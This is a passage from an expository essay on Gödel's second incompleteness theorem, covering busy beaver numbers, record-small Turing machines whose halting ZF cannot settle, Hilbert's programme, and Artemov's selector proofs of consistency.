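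A problem with only one instance is always decidable. For example, if one program prints "yes" and another prints "no", one of them correctly answers whether ZFC is consistent. This doesn't tell us which program is correct, but it shows that the undecidability of the halting problem implies nothing about ZFC in particular.

People often prove that particular programs never halt. For example, a program whose only instructions are to print 0 and return to its first line obviously runs forever. The best evidence that people can also do this in harder cases comes from the busy beaver game, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962.

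The game uses Turing machines, very simple programs that work on an endless tape of squares, each holding a 0 or a 1. The machine looks at one square at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. For each state and each symbol, a table lists what to write, which way to move and which state comes next. A two-state machine looks like this:

| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
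|---|---|---|
| A | Write 1, move right, switch to B | Write 1, move left, switch to B |
| B | Write 1, move left, switch to A | Halt |

When this machine starts in state A on a tape of 0s, it halts at its sixth step and leaves four 1s on the tape. Of the 6,561 two-state machines, none that halts runs longer. The busy beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state machine takes before halting, so BB(2) is 6. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), finding BB(n) means listing all the n-state machines, discarding those that never halt and timing the rest. The hard part is proving that each discarded machine runs forever.

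In 1963 Radó thought finding the four-state Busy Beaver value was "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady published the answer, 107, in 1983, and in 1990 he predicted that nobody would ever prove the five-state value. An online group did so in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) gives BB(5) as 47,176,870. There are 16,679,880,978,201 five-state machines, but the group only had to determine whether 181,385,789 of them halt, after removing machines that differed from others only in irrelevant ways.

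They wrote programs that each recognise a large family of machines and prove whether they halt. To prove that a machine runs forever, most of these programs find a collection of situations that includes the starting one, that the machine cannot leave, and that includes no halting situation. The previous section's argument about the toy theory with two sentences has the same form, because no step leads from lines other than 0=1 to the line 0=1.

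All these programs failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. A computer simulating a billion billion steps per second would take over 10²⁶ years to reach that point, so people used reasoning to prove that the machine never halts. Coq checked the whole proof. In July 2026 Marcelo Fornet used Claude to translate the proof into Lean, except for the parts covering two of the thirteen machines, and the translation was complete by 25 July, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly newsletter of the busy beaver community.

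People can also prove that some large machines never halt. Yuri Matiyasevich, Stefan O'Rear and Aaronson built a 744-state machine that halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026, and Lean checked the proof, so this machine runs forever.

### What the second theorem adds

Undecidability does limit what a single theory can prove. Suppose that T is consistent, includes Robinson's arithmetic and proves "X never halts" for every program X that never halts. We could then solve the halting problem by running any given X while searching for a proof in T that it never halts. Either X would halt or we would find a proof, and we could trust the proof because a consistent theory that includes Robinson's arithmetic proves no false universal sentence. The halting problem is unsolvable, so there must be some program that never halts although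 T does not prove that it never halts.

The second theorem identifies the program that this argument leaves unspecified, which is C, the program that searches T for contradictions. Unlike the undecidability of the halting problem, the theorem therefore concerns one theory at a time, but it limits only what that theory itself proves. Another theory may well prove that C never halts.

*CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (Carneiro, 2026) gives a fully formalised proof in Lean's logic that ZF is consistent, using only the extra assumption that every statement is either true or false. The proof shows that Lean's logic is not much weaker than ZF even without a form of the axiom of choice. It was natural to expect otherwise, since earlier proofs of this kind used one.

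By the second theorem, ZF cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so Lean's logic must assume something that ZF does not in order to prove it. Bresolin and Mamino (2026) recall in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* that Lean's logic is consistent exactly if ZFC is consistent together with the axiom that there are infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that ZFC does not prove that any exist. People who doubt ZF are unlikely to accept a proof that assumes so much, but their reason for rejecting it has nothing to do with the halting problem.

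### The smallest known machines that search set theory

In principle, ZF might be unable to settle whether even a short, innocent-looking program halts. Turing machines give a definite way to measure how complicated a program must be for this to happen, because the number of states can't be reduced by choosing a convenient programming language.

Yedidia (2015), a student at MIT, described the first explicit machine, which has 340,943 states, in *A relatively small turing machine whose behavior is independent of set theory*. The next year Yedidia and his supervisor, Aaronson, reduced this to 7,910. They estimated that compiling a direct search of ZFC would take millions of states, so they used a combinatorial statement by Harvey Friedman that was easier to program. They also had the machine write a compact program on its tape and run it with a built-in interpreter, which took about 4,000 states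 but saved many more.

Aaronson points out in *The Busy Beaver Frontier* that the word "explicit" is essential here. Otherwise one could define a one-state machine as "the one that halts at once if ZF is inconsistent and runs forever if it is consistent". Some machine fits this description, but nobody could write down its table without already knowing whether ZF is consistent.

The table below follows BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, leaving out a few intermediate records.

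| States | Date | Found by | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson | None formal; relies on a result of Friedman's with no published proof |
| 1,919 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear | None formal |
| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear | None formal |
| 745 | July 2023 | Johannes Riebel | None formal; described in a bachelor's thesis |
| 643 | July 2024 | Rohan Ridenour | None formal |
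| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew Wade | None formal |
| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid | None formal |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira, with ChatGPT | Proof in Rocq |
| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer, with ChatGPT | Proof in Rocq |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov | Proof in Rocq |

The 7,910-state machine halts exactly if ZF together with an additional axiom, the Stationary Ramsey Property, is inconsistent. If it halted, the contradiction might be due to the additional axiom, and ZF itself might still be consistent. All the later machines halt exactly if ZF is inconsistent. O'Rear's, Riebel's and Wade's machines search for a contradiction in ZF without the axiom of regularity, a theory that is consistent exactly if ZF and ZFC are.

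The proofs in Rocq matter because people can't find mistakes in such machines by testing. A correct machine that searches a consistent theory runs forever, and so do many faulty ones. Ligocki and House described the machines in the results up to 432 states as technical enough to hide minor bugs, and Ligocki knew of no attempt at formal verification. Formal proofs followed in October 2026, when the record fell from 432 states to 215 within eleven days. ChatGPT helped find the 254-state and 230-state machines, and Claude helped write all three formal proofs.

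Much of the saving comes from choosing which theory to search. The machine can search any theory that is consistent exactly if ZF is, even one that doesn't look much like the usual axioms. According to theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, the 230-state machine searches a theory that seems to have just one pattern of axioms.

A 192-state machine followed on 16 November, but it searches for a contradiction in New Foundations, an alternative set theory that the American philosopher W. V. Quine proposed in 1937. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes an account of how an anonymous contributor found the machine with GPT-6 Astra, and of a Lean proof that a simpler theory is strong enough to reproduce New Foundations. The machine isn't a new record for ZF, because ZF proves that New Foundations is consistent and hence that the machine never halts. PA cannot prove this, so 192 is a record for PA.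 The smallest machine that searches PA itself has 372 states.

The true limit for ZF may be far lower. ZF can prove the value of BB(5), since the Coq proof uses no methods beyond ZF. The first value that ZF cannot prove therefore lies between BB(6) and BB(215). Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that ZF does not prove the value of BB(20) and that PA does not prove the value of BB(10). He based this partly on how quickly the upper bounds had fallen, and they have fallen a long way since.

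But a busy beaver value can be hard to find without being unprovable. BB(6) is still unknown, because finding it requires determining whether a six-state machine called Antihydra halts, and its behaviour resembles a notoriously difficult problem in number theory. Stérin and Woods (2021), in *On the hardness of knowing busy beaver values BB(15) and BB(5, 4)*, built a 15-state machine that halts exactly if some power of 2 beyond 2⁸ has no digit 2 in base 3. Paul Erdős conjectured that no such power exists. A 25-state machine halts exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is false. ZF may prove both conjectures, with proofs that nobody has found yet.

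### Why busy beaver numbers are no practical test

Suppose we knew that every 215-state machine that halts does so within b steps. We could then run Reshetnikov's machine for b steps. If it halted, we would have found a contradiction in ZF. If it were still running after b steps, it would never halt, and ZF would be consistent. Aaronson credits Oscar Cunningham with the observation that PA plus an axiom stating the correct value of BB(215) proves that ZF is consistent.

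If ZF is consistent, it can't prove the value of BB(215). Suppose ZF proved "BB(215) is b" for some number b. Since the machine never halts, it is still running after b steps, and ZF can prove this by calculation. ZF would then prove that the machine never halts, and so prove its own consistency, which the second theorem rules out. The same holds for every larger number of states, because we can add unused states to the machine. ZF does prove that BB(215) exists, because a finite collection of numbers always has a largest one.

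Hardly anyone doubts that BB(2) is 6, whatever axioms we choose, so Aaronson asks at which n the value of BB(n) is supposed to become vague. If it never does, then BB(215) is a definite number and whether ZF is consistent is a matter of fact. This argument seems to me to work only for people who already accept that every program either halts or runs forever, but almost everybody does.

The procedure is useless for checking ZF, however, because BB(215) is far too large. Even for six states, BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* gives a lower bound of 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8, where 10↑↑8 is a tower of eight 10s, each the exponent of the one below. The bound is a tower of 10s whose height is the value of a second tower, and the height of that second tower is 10↑↑8. No physical computer could take that many steps, and BB(215) is larger still.

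Using BB(215) to check whether ZF is consistent would also be circular. To establish the value of BB(215), we would have to determine whether each 215-state machine halts, including the one that searches for a contradiction in ZF, so we would already know whether ZF is consistent.

Running the machine for as long as we can doesn't help much either. Aaronson and Yedidia ran theirs for about a day, and it did not halt. They had used the same method to build a machine that checks whether all square numbers are less than 5, and that one ran for more than an hour before it reached 9.

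## Is a theory more doubtful because it cannot prove its own consistency?

The second theorem is not a good reason to doubt the theories it covers, such as arithmetic, though many people think it is. It would be a good reason if consistent theories usually proved their own consistency and inconsistent theories did not, but the four cases in the table show otherwise. In the table, PA* is Peano arithmetic (PA) plus the negation of Con(PA), and PA is assumed to be sound.

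| Theory | Is it consistent? | Does it prove its own consistency sentence? | Does it prove the negation of that sentence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA | Yes | No | No |
| PA with 0=1 as an extra axiom | No | Yes | Yes |
| Willard's theories | Yes | Yes | No |
| PA* | Yes | No | Yes |

PA with 0=1 as an axiom proves every sentence, including the statement of its own consistency. The theorem does not apply to Willard's theories, which have their own consistency as an axiom, because they do not prove that any two numbers have a product.

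An axiom in which a theory refers to itself looks contrived, so Pakhomov (2019) constructed a theory without one in *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency*. Some of its axioms are general principles about sets, for example that two sets with the same members are identical. The others state, for each number separately, that a set representing that number exists. The theory therefore proves that 5 and 1,000,000 exist, but not that every number has a next number. It proves its own consistency because any one proof uses only finitely many axioms, and some finite collection of sets satisfies all the axioms used, so the proof can't end in a contradiction.

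### A consistent theory that proves its own inconsistency

PA* looks as if it must contradict itself, but it is consistent if PA is. The argument has four steps:

1. If PA* proved 0=1, PA would prove Con(PA), because using a sentence as an extra axiom has the same effect as assuming it at the start of a proof. The second theorem rules this out if PA is consistent. So PA* is consistent if PA is, just like ZFC with the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent".
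2. PA* has the axiom "some number codes a proof of 0=1 in PA".
3. PA* proves that every number that codes a proof in PA also codes a proof in PA*. The two theories have the same rules, and every axiom of PA is an axiom of PA*.
4. From steps 2 and 3, PA* proves "some number codes a proof of 0=1 in PA*", which is the negation of Con(PA*).

The theorem in step 4 is false, since by step 1 PA* has no proof of 0=1. Siavashi (2016) points out in *On Reliability of the Meta-Mathematical Notions Defined by Gödel’s Coding Method* that PA* proves that 0=1 has a proof in PA*, but doesn't prove 0=1. He concludes from cases like this that sentences constructed by Gödel's numbering are unreliable as statements about consistency. The logician Peter Smith, whom he quotes, gives a simpler explanation, which is that PA* has a false axiom, so it isn't surprising that some of its theorems are false. I find this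 more convincing because, as Visser argued against Kreisel, a consistency sentence is about the natural numbers, whichever theory we use to prove or refute it.

As with ZFC, nonstandard models explain how this is possible. In any model of PA*, some element e satisfies the definition of "the code of a proof of 0=1 in PA". For each natural number n, PA proves by calculation that n is not such a code, so e must be one of the extra elements.

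The "proof" coded by e obeys all the rules as the model interprets them, but nobody could write it down. PA proves that each finite collection of its own axioms is consistent, so at least one line of this "proof" must be an "induction axiom" that is coded by an extra element and corresponds to no actual sentence. Bezboruah and Shepherdson's model of Robinson's arithmetic also contains a faulty proof, but that model violates induction. Every model of PA* satisfies all the induction axioms of PA, so induction can't rule these models out.

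*The consistency of inconsistency claims*, an Oxford University Press blog post, points out that adding the true sentence Con(PA*) to PA* produces a contradiction, because PA* already proves its negation, while adding the false sentence "PA* is inconsistent" does not. The post therefore suggests that when we believe a theory is consistent but aren't sure it is true, it may be safer to add the claim that it is inconsistent than the claim that it is consistent, and asks how this can be right. It is right only in the sense that the enlarged theory contains no contradiction. Someone who thinks PA* is consistent but false can believe Con(PA*) without contradiction, because they don't have to believe the axioms of PA*.

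### What would a proof in the theory itself be worth?

PA* and the inconsistent theory in the table show that a consistent theory can prove its own inconsistency and an inconsistent theory can prove its own consistency.

Torkel Franzén, a Swedish logician who wrote a book on the misuse of Gödel's theorems, argued that the second theorem therefore gives us no new reason for doubt. If we have no doubts about the consistency of PA, the theorem shouldn't raise any. If we do have doubts, a proof of Con(PA) in PA wouldn't remove them, because it would rest on the axioms that we doubt. The logician Raymond Smullyan, whom Siavashi also quotes, compared trusting a theory because it proves its own consistency to trusting a man because he says he never lies.

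Pakhomov's theory is not a counterexample, even though the reasoning behind its consistency proof is informative, because we can follow that reasoning without trusting the theory. The reasoning persuades us because each step is convincing, and the theory's ability to carry it out gives us no further reason to accept the conclusion.

Among the theories covered by Gödel's theorem, only the inconsistent ones prove their own consistency sentences. Showing that PA has no proof of Con(PA) would therefore show that PA is consistent, so we should hope that no such proof exists.

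In a 2010 lecture, the Fields medallist Vladimir Voevodsky described the theorem as a step towards proving that PA and many other theories are inconsistent. But deriving a contradiction in PA from the theorem would require a proof of Con(PA) in PA, and nobody has one. Smith (2008), answering a reader's question on the website AskPhilosophers, similarly argues that people would need an independent proof of ZFC's consistency if they had specific grounds for worry, but that they have none.

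Franzén's argument assumes that a doubter doubts the whole theory. Someone might instead trust simple reasoning about numbers and doubt only the axioms about infinite sets. A proof of Con(ZFC) that used only such reasoning would give this person an excellent reason to believe that ZFC is consistent. The second theorem rules out this kind of proof too, which was a real loss.

### Hilbert's programme

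David Hilbert had hoped for this kind of proof. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program*, he had shown in the 1890s that geometry is consistent by interpreting it in terms of real numbers, so that a contradiction in geometry would produce one in the theory of real numbers. This left open whether the theory of real numbers was itself consistent, and in 1900 he included a direct proof of its consistency in his list of open problems.

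In the early 1920s Hilbert proposed putting all of classical mathematics into a formal theory and then proving the theory consistent by "finitary" reasoning. He was partly replying to L. E. J. Brouwer and Hermann Weyl, who objected to reasoning that treats infinite collections as if they were given as a whole. By "finitary" reasoning he meant reasoning about concrete signs, such as the strokes 1, 11 and 111, that we can take in completely. Formal proofs are also finite strings of signs, even when they are about infinite sets, so finitary reasoning can deal with them.

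Zach (2026), in *Hilbert's Program and Infinity*, explains Hilbert's preferred method, which replaces phrases like "there is a number with property A" by a special term for the smallest number with property A. If no number has the property, the term can stand for any number. Two kinds of axioms require that if some number has A, the term's value has A and is no larger than any other number with A. All the other axioms can be checked by calculation once every term has a value.

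Suppose that someone derives the false statement "0 is not equal to 0" with the help of just one such term. We can then show that this is impossible:

1. Replace the term by 0 throughout the derivation. We can now calculate whether each line is true or false.
2. If all the axioms are true after the replacement, then every line is true, because modus ponens leads only from truths to truths. But the last line is false, so at least one axiom must be false.
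3. The false axiom must be one that says the term has property A if a certain number k does. So k has property A and 0 does not. Check the numbers from 1 to k and find the smallest one, n, that has A.
4. Replace the term by n instead. All the axioms are now true, so the last line must be true as well. Since it is false, there is no such derivation.

The search in step 3 ends at k at the latest, so the argument never needs an infinite collection. The argument is harder with many terms, because some may occur inside others. Correcting the value of one term can then make an axiom about another false, so the procedure has to revise its earlier choices. To complete the consistency proof, someone must show that the procedure always stops.

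In 1928 Hilbert told the International Congress of Mathematicians in Bologna that Wilhelm Ackermann and John von Neumann had proved number theory consistent, and that the proof for the theory of real numbers lacked only one elementary theorem. Murawski writes that Hilbert realised only after Gödel's 1931 paper that Ackermann's proof covered just a fragment of number theory. Von Neumann also found a counterexample to Ackermann's procedure. Zach explains that one can prove that a suitable procedure for PA always stops, but the proof requires a form of induction that goes beyond finitary reasoning.

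### What the theorem did to the programme

The second theorem shows that no cleverer method could have avoided this difficulty. Let S be a weak theory that we trust, and let T be a strong theory that proves everything S proves and that we want to prove consistent. If T is consistent, S cannot prove Con(T), because T would then prove it too and, by the second theorem, would be inconsistent. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* argues that the theorem matters for this reason, and not because a theory's proof of its own consistency would have been worth anything.

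The argument works only if S is part of T. The main disagreement came to be over whether finitary reasoning met this condition. Von Neumann heard Gödel announce his first theorem in Königsberg in September 1930. He soon wrote to Gödel that he had derived the second theorem from it, but Gödel already had the result. Von Neumann was certain that a formal theory such as Gödel's could express every finitary argument, so he concluded that Hilbert's plan was impossible. *In the Shadow of Incompleteness* reports that the French logician Jacques Herbrand also thought the theorems undermined the programme.

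Gödel wrote in his 1931 paper that the theorem did not contradict Hilbert's standpoint, which required only that some finitary consistency proof exist. He thought there might conceivably be finitary proofs that his formal theory could not express. Paul Bernays, Hilbert's closest collaborator, agreed in a letter of January 1931 that the question was "in no way" settled.

Hilbert tried to make use of this possibility. In 1931 he proposed a finitary version of the ω-rule (omega rule): if a method proves that each particular number has a certain property, we may conclude that every number has it. He went further in his 1934 foreword to his and Bernays's *Grundlagen der Mathematik* (Foundations of Mathematics), where he called it a mistake to think that Gödel's results had made his proof theory unworkable. In his view, they showed only that consistency proofs for stronger theories must use the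 finitary standpoint in a sharper way.

In his own, more sober preface to that volume, Bernays explains that the book was nearly finished when the work of Herbrand and Gödel changed the whole field (translated in Wirth 2018, *A Most Interesting Draft for Hilbert and Bernays' "Grundlagen der Mathematik"*). Taking account of that work delayed the book considerably and made it so long that it became two volumes.

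Detlefsen (1979), in *On Interpreting Gödel's Second Theorem*, defends something like Hilbert's ω-rule. He argues that, for a finitist, "every number has this property" just means that we have a method of proving it for any given number, so the rule belongs to finitary reasoning. Adding the relevant instance of the rule to PA makes Con(PA) provable, because for each number *n*, PA can prove that *n* does not code a proof of 0=1. The result is no longer a formal theory, but Detlefsen thinks Hilbert's programme does not require the finitary side to be one.

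The obvious method is to decode each number and check that it isn't a proof of 0=1. To apply the rule, we would have to know that this method succeeds for every number. It does so only if PA is consistent, so we would already have to know the conclusion.

Gödel's reservation has not held up well. Logicians still disagree about what counts as finitary. William Tait identifies it with a theory of simple step-by-step calculations that is weaker than PA, Charles Parsons allows even less, and Georg Kreisel allows as much as PA. But on all three accounts, PA includes finitary reasoning, so finitary reasoning can't prove Con(PA) if PA is consistent. Gödel came to think his theorems refuted the programme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Did the Incompleteness Theorems Refute Hilbert's Program?* reports that he had informally convinced himself by 1933 and later gave most of the credit to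 Turing's precise definition of a formal system.

Some logicians think Gödel's first theorem was already enough to defeat Hilbert's program. Craig Smorynski argued in 1977 that Hilbert also wanted finitary reasoning to prove every universal sentence about numbers that the rest of mathematics proves. If finitary reasoning forms a consistent formal theory, the first theorem provides a true universal sentence that it can't prove but ordinary mathematics can. Detlefsen replied that Hilbert needed only that the rest of mathematics never conflict with finitary reasoning. The first theorem doesn't rule out this weaker goal, but someone still has to show that there is no conflict, and the second theorem applies to that task.

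Mackereth (2024) points out in *The Philosophical Significance of Gödel's Dialectica Translation* that Hilbert's school nevertheless kept working on consistency proofs for decades. Its members had to use stronger methods, as Gerhard Gentzen did when he proved PA consistent in 1936.

### Can a consistency proof add to our knowledge?

If a proof of Con(T) has to use something that T does not prove, a person who doubts T might have no reason to accept the proof either. Resnik (1974), in *On the philosophical significance of consistency proofs*, argues that when a theory is as strong as any that we are willing to take seriously, a consistency proof for it "will yield no epistemological gain". He allows that weaker theories such as PA may be different, since a proof might use methods that differ from the theory's own without being stronger. For set theory, he concludes that a convincing proof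 is impossible, that the sceptic demands too much, and that we should treat the axioms as hypotheses that we may have to change.

Detlefsen argues that the second theorem does not support this conclusion. He first considers a broader claim, which he finds in the work of Evert Beth and Paul Cohen, that any consistency proof for T must rest on premises more doubtful than those of any proof in T. He gives a counterexample for ZF.

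ZF has infinitely many axioms, most of which follow a few general patterns. If an axiom is extremely long, our only reason for believing it may be that we believe all axioms of that pattern. A finite list L that includes such axioms is therefore as doubtful as ZF as a whole, and Detlefsen infers that Con(L) is as doubtful as Con(ZF). But ZF proves the consistency of each finite list of its own axioms, so Con(L) follows from finitely many axioms of ZF and is no more doubtful than they are. By Detlefsen's inference, the same holds for Con(ZF). Since Con(ZF) trivially follows from itself, there is a consistency proof for ZF whose premise is no more doubtful than the premises of some proof in ZF.

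The step from L to Con(L) is debatable, because two lists of axioms can be equally doubtful for different reasons. But the conclusion is still plausible, because consistency is a weaker property than truth. Anyone who accepts the axioms of ZF as true should accept Con(ZF), and someone who rejects an axiom as false may still think ZF is consistent.

Detlefsen admits that a one-line proof of Con(ZF) from Con(ZF) won't convince anybody. The claim worth defending is that every *informative* consistency proof for a theory T must use premises at least as doubtful as T itself. He replies that the theorem implies only that some premise is unprovable in T. It doesn't follow that this premise is hard to believe, because nobody designed T to include everything that is easier to believe than its own axioms. He thinks Gentzen's proof gives at least some support to the view that such premises exist for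 PA.

Detlefsen also doubts that there is a theory "as strong as we are willing to entertain seriously". If we take T seriously, we should also take seriously the theory that adds Con(T) to T, which is stronger but hardly more doubtful. The same argument applies to the stronger theory, so we never reach a strongest one.

This is a good objection to Resnik's wording, but his practical point still holds. People who doubt ZFC gain nothing from a theory that adds Con(ZFC) to it. Detlefsen is right that Gödel's theorem does not exclude a proof of Con(ZFC) from premises that doubters would accept, but nobody has found one. The essay *Gödel's second incompleteness theorem* notes that logicians have used new kinds of abstract reasoning to prove various other theories consistent, but not ZFC. The proofs for ZFC essentially amount to observing that its axioms are true and therefore consistent, and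 people who doubt that ZFC is consistent will not grant that its axioms are true.

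## Can a theory verify its own consistency one derivation at a time?

If Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent, it cannot prove that no derivation in PA ends in 0=1. But for each derivation that anyone could write down, PA does prove that it does not end in 0=1. Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, has argued since 2019 that PA can therefore prove its own consistency, and that logicians have drawn the wrong conclusion from Gödel's theorem since the 1930s. His critics accept most of the mathematics but deny that it amounts to a consistency proof. I think the critics are right, although Artemov's argument has helped clarify which proofs the theorem rules out.

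### Mostowski's theorem

Artemov starts from Andrzej Mostowski's 1952 theorem that PA proves the consistency of every finite set of its own axioms.

The obvious way to show that some axioms are consistent is to argue that they are true, that the rules of inference lead only from truths to truths, and that 0=1 is false. To carry out this argument in PA for all of PA's axioms, we would need an arithmetical formula that picks out the codes of all true sentences. Tarski showed that there is no such formula. If there were, we could use it to construct a sentence that is true if and only if it is not true, just as Gödel constructed a sentence that is true if and only if it is unprovable.

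Tarski's argument leaves room for partial truth definitions, which cover only sentences up to a certain complexity. Logicians measure complexity by how often "there is a number" and "for every number" alternate at the start of a sentence. Each definition uses the one before:

- **Level 0.** These sentences contain no unlimited "there is" or "for every", so a calculation determines whether they are true.
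- **Level 1.** "There is a number x with property A", where A is of level 0, is true if some number n makes "n has property A" true by the level-0 definition.
- **Level 2.** "There is a number x such that every number y stands in relation B to it" is true if there is some number n for which "some number does not stand in relation B to n" is not true by the level-1 definition.

The formulas get longer at each level, so no formula built this way covers all levels. But for any sentence A of level n, PA proves that A's code satisfies the level-n definition if and only if A.

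Let n be the highest level among the axioms in a finite list of PA's axioms. PA proves each of these axioms, so it also proves that each is true by the level-n definition. It proves that the rules preserve this kind of truth and that 0=1 doesn't have it. A derivation from the list might contain sentences of a higher level than n, but Gerhard Gentzen's method for removing detours from proofs turns any derivation of 0=1 from these axioms into one without such sentences. PA can prove that the method works.

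For each finite list of PA's axioms, Mostowski's theorem gives a proof in PA that the list is consistent. The proofs differ from list to list and need induction for more and more complicated properties, and no single proof in PA covers all the lists. So although every derivation in PA uses only finitely many axioms, PA cannot combine these proofs to conclude that no derivation ends in 0=1.

### A program that writes a proof for each derivation

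Artemov first presented his argument in *The Provability of Consistency* (2019) and refined it in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024). He turns Mostowski's reasoning into a program that takes any derivation D in PA and writes a PA-proof that D does not end in 0=1. His 2026 survey, *Provability of Consistency*, describes it roughly as follows:

1. The program reads D and finds a level n at least as high as the level of every line.
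2. It writes a PA-proof that every axiom in D is true by the level-n definition, and that every step in D preserves this, so every line of D is true by that definition.
3. It adds a PA-proof that 0=1 is not true by the level-n definition.
4. It concludes that 0=1 is not a line of D.

The program can compute from D how complicated the lines are, so it doesn't need Gentzen's method. It always halts, because it computes a limit for each of its loops in advance. PA also proves that the program always succeeds. Artemov calls the program a "selector" and PA's proof that it succeeds a "verifier". Together they form a selector proof.

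| Statement | Does PA prove it? |
|---|---|
| "D does not end in 0=1", for any particular derivation D | Yes |
| "For every x, the program's output for x is a PA-proof that x does not code a derivation of 0=1" | Yes |
| "For every x, x does not code a derivation of 0=1", which is Con(PA) | Not if PA is consistent |

Artemov argues that mathematicians have always used selector proofs without naming them. Textbooks state, for example, that PA proves the principle of complete induction: if each number has a property whenever all smaller numbers have it, then every number has it. PA has no single sentence for this principle, only a separate one for each property. Textbooks give a recipe for proving any of these sentences, and it is easy to see that the recipe always works.

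Artemov gives another example in reply to a question that M. Vardi asked him in 2021. A sequence of theories starts with PA, and each later theory adds an axiom stating that the previous one is consistent. Let U be the theory that contains all the axioms of these theories. Any derivation in U uses finitely many axioms, so it already belongs to one of the theories in the sequence, and the next axiom states that this theory is consistent. The derivation therefore doesn't end in 0=1. By the second theorem, U does not prove Con(U) if U is consistent, so Vardi wanted to know what was wrong with the argument. Artemov answers that nothing is wrong with it, because it is a selector proof and doesn't prove Con(U).

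He also thinks this is the kind of proof Hilbert wanted, because Hilbert's substitution method (see the previous section) dealt with one derivation at a time.

### Which consistency proofs the second theorem excludes

Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, examines the mathematics of selector proofs without taking sides on what they mean. He observes that if all the proofs the program writes use axioms from a single finite list, then PA has an ordinary proof of the general statement. For any finite list of its axioms, PA proves that the sentences of any fixed level that follow from the list are true, so it can prove that everything the program proves is true.

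Artemov's *Non-Compact Proofs* (2025) calls selector proofs of this kind "compact". A compact selector proof of PA's consistency would yield a proof of Con(PA) in PA, so the second theorem rules it out. The theorem does not rule out Artemov's program, because more complicated derivations require induction for more complicated properties, and no finite list of axioms provides all the induction needed. He presents this as an answer to the logician Lev Beklemishev, who had asked which consistency proofs the theorem prohibits.

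Another of Gadsby's results matters more for the dispute. For any mechanical check F on numbers, PA has a selector proof of the statements "0 passes F", "1 passes F" and so on if and only if PA proves "if Con(PA), then every number passes F".

To prove one direction, suppose PA has a selector proof and some number n fails F. A calculation gives a PA-proof that n fails, and the program gives a PA-proof that n passes, so PA is inconsistent. We can formalize this argument in PA, so PA proves that if PA is consistent, every number passes.

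For the other direction, suppose PA proves "if Con(PA), then every number passes F". We can write a program that takes a number n and applies F to it. If n passes, the program writes out the calculation as a proof. If n fails, PA must be inconsistent, so the program searches for a contradiction, eventually finds one, and derives "n passes F" from it. PA proves that the program produces a proof of "n passes F" for every n.

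We can now let F be the check that a number does not code a derivation of 0=1 in some theory W. Then PA has a selector proof that W is consistent exactly if PA proves "if Con(PA), then Con(W)", which is a relative consistency proof for W. Gadsby credits this result to Aleksandar Ignjatović. It determines how far the method reaches:

- If W is PA, the condition is "if Con(PA), then Con(PA)", which is trivially provable.
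- If W is PA with Con(PA) as an extra axiom, the condition fails. Otherwise W would prove its own consistency, contradicting the second theorem. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire each pointed out this limit to Artemov in 2019.
- If W is ZF, the condition fails too. ZF proves Con(PA), so if PA proved "if Con(PA), then Con(ZF)", ZF would prove Con(ZF).
- If W is PA with the axiom that there is no "slow" proof of 0=1 (see the section on why theories can't prove their own consistency), the condition holds. PA therefore has selector proofs of consistency for some theories stronger than itself.

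Artemov accepts these limits and writes in his survey that proving ZF consistent in PA "remains out of reach". So his method doesn't help with Hilbert's original aim of justifying strong theories by weaker ones. Within a given theory, it applies only to that theory's consistency by its own standards, or to the consistency of theories that must be consistent if the given theory is.

### A cheap program that does the same

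The program in the second half of Gadsby's argument gives no reason to think that a derivation is free of contradictions. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner 2026) describes a version that works for every formal theory T with a modest amount of arithmetic. Given a number, the program checks whether it codes a derivation of 0=1 in T. If it doesn't, the program writes out the check as a proof that the number does not code such a derivation. If it does, the program adds a few lines to that derivation to prove the same statement, since a contradiction proves anything. T proves that the program always succeeds, whether or not T is consistent.

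The philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck raised this problem on a mailing list in April 2019. Heck showed that a fragment of PA proves the claim "for every number n, T proves that n does not code a derivation of 0=1", even when T is PA with 0=1 as an extra axiom. Artemov (2019) replied in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* that Heck had misunderstood him, because he had himself rejected this claim as an account of consistency. Heck (2019) responded that Artemov had rejected the claim in his paper only because one argument for it relied on PA being sound, and that Heck's own argument did not rely on this.

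Artemov discusses this program in his 2024 paper and agrees that it does not prove consistency. He argues that a selector proof of consistency must formalise a genuine mathematical argument that each derivation is free of contradictions, whereas this program would supply "a fake proof" if it met a contradiction. Someone has to judge informally whether a program meets this requirement, but he points out that we make a similar judgement when we reject Rosser's sentence as an expression of consistency. That is a fair reply, but it means we can't use a proof-checking program to determine whether a selector proof is the right kind.

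Grobner makes the requirement more precise and extends Artemov's result to ZF. His better program lists the axioms that occur in a derivation, writes a ZF-proof that these axioms are consistent, and concludes that the derivation doesn't end in 0=1. This works because ZF, like PA, proves the consistency of each finite set of its own axioms, and a program can write these proofs. Grobner regards the result as more than a separate check of each derivation, because one program handles them all, but less than a proof of Con(ZF).

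The better program does not distinguish consistent theories from inconsistent ones either. Grobner proves his result for every formal theory in the language of arithmetic that extends PA, consistent or not. These theories include PA with 0=1 as an extra axiom. When a derivation uses this axiom, the theory still proves that the axioms in the derivation are consistent, because it proves everything. The result also covers PA*, the consistent theory from the previous section that proves its own inconsistency. Since PA, PA* and an inconsistent theory all have selector proofs of their own consistency, such a proof is no evidence that a theory is consistent.

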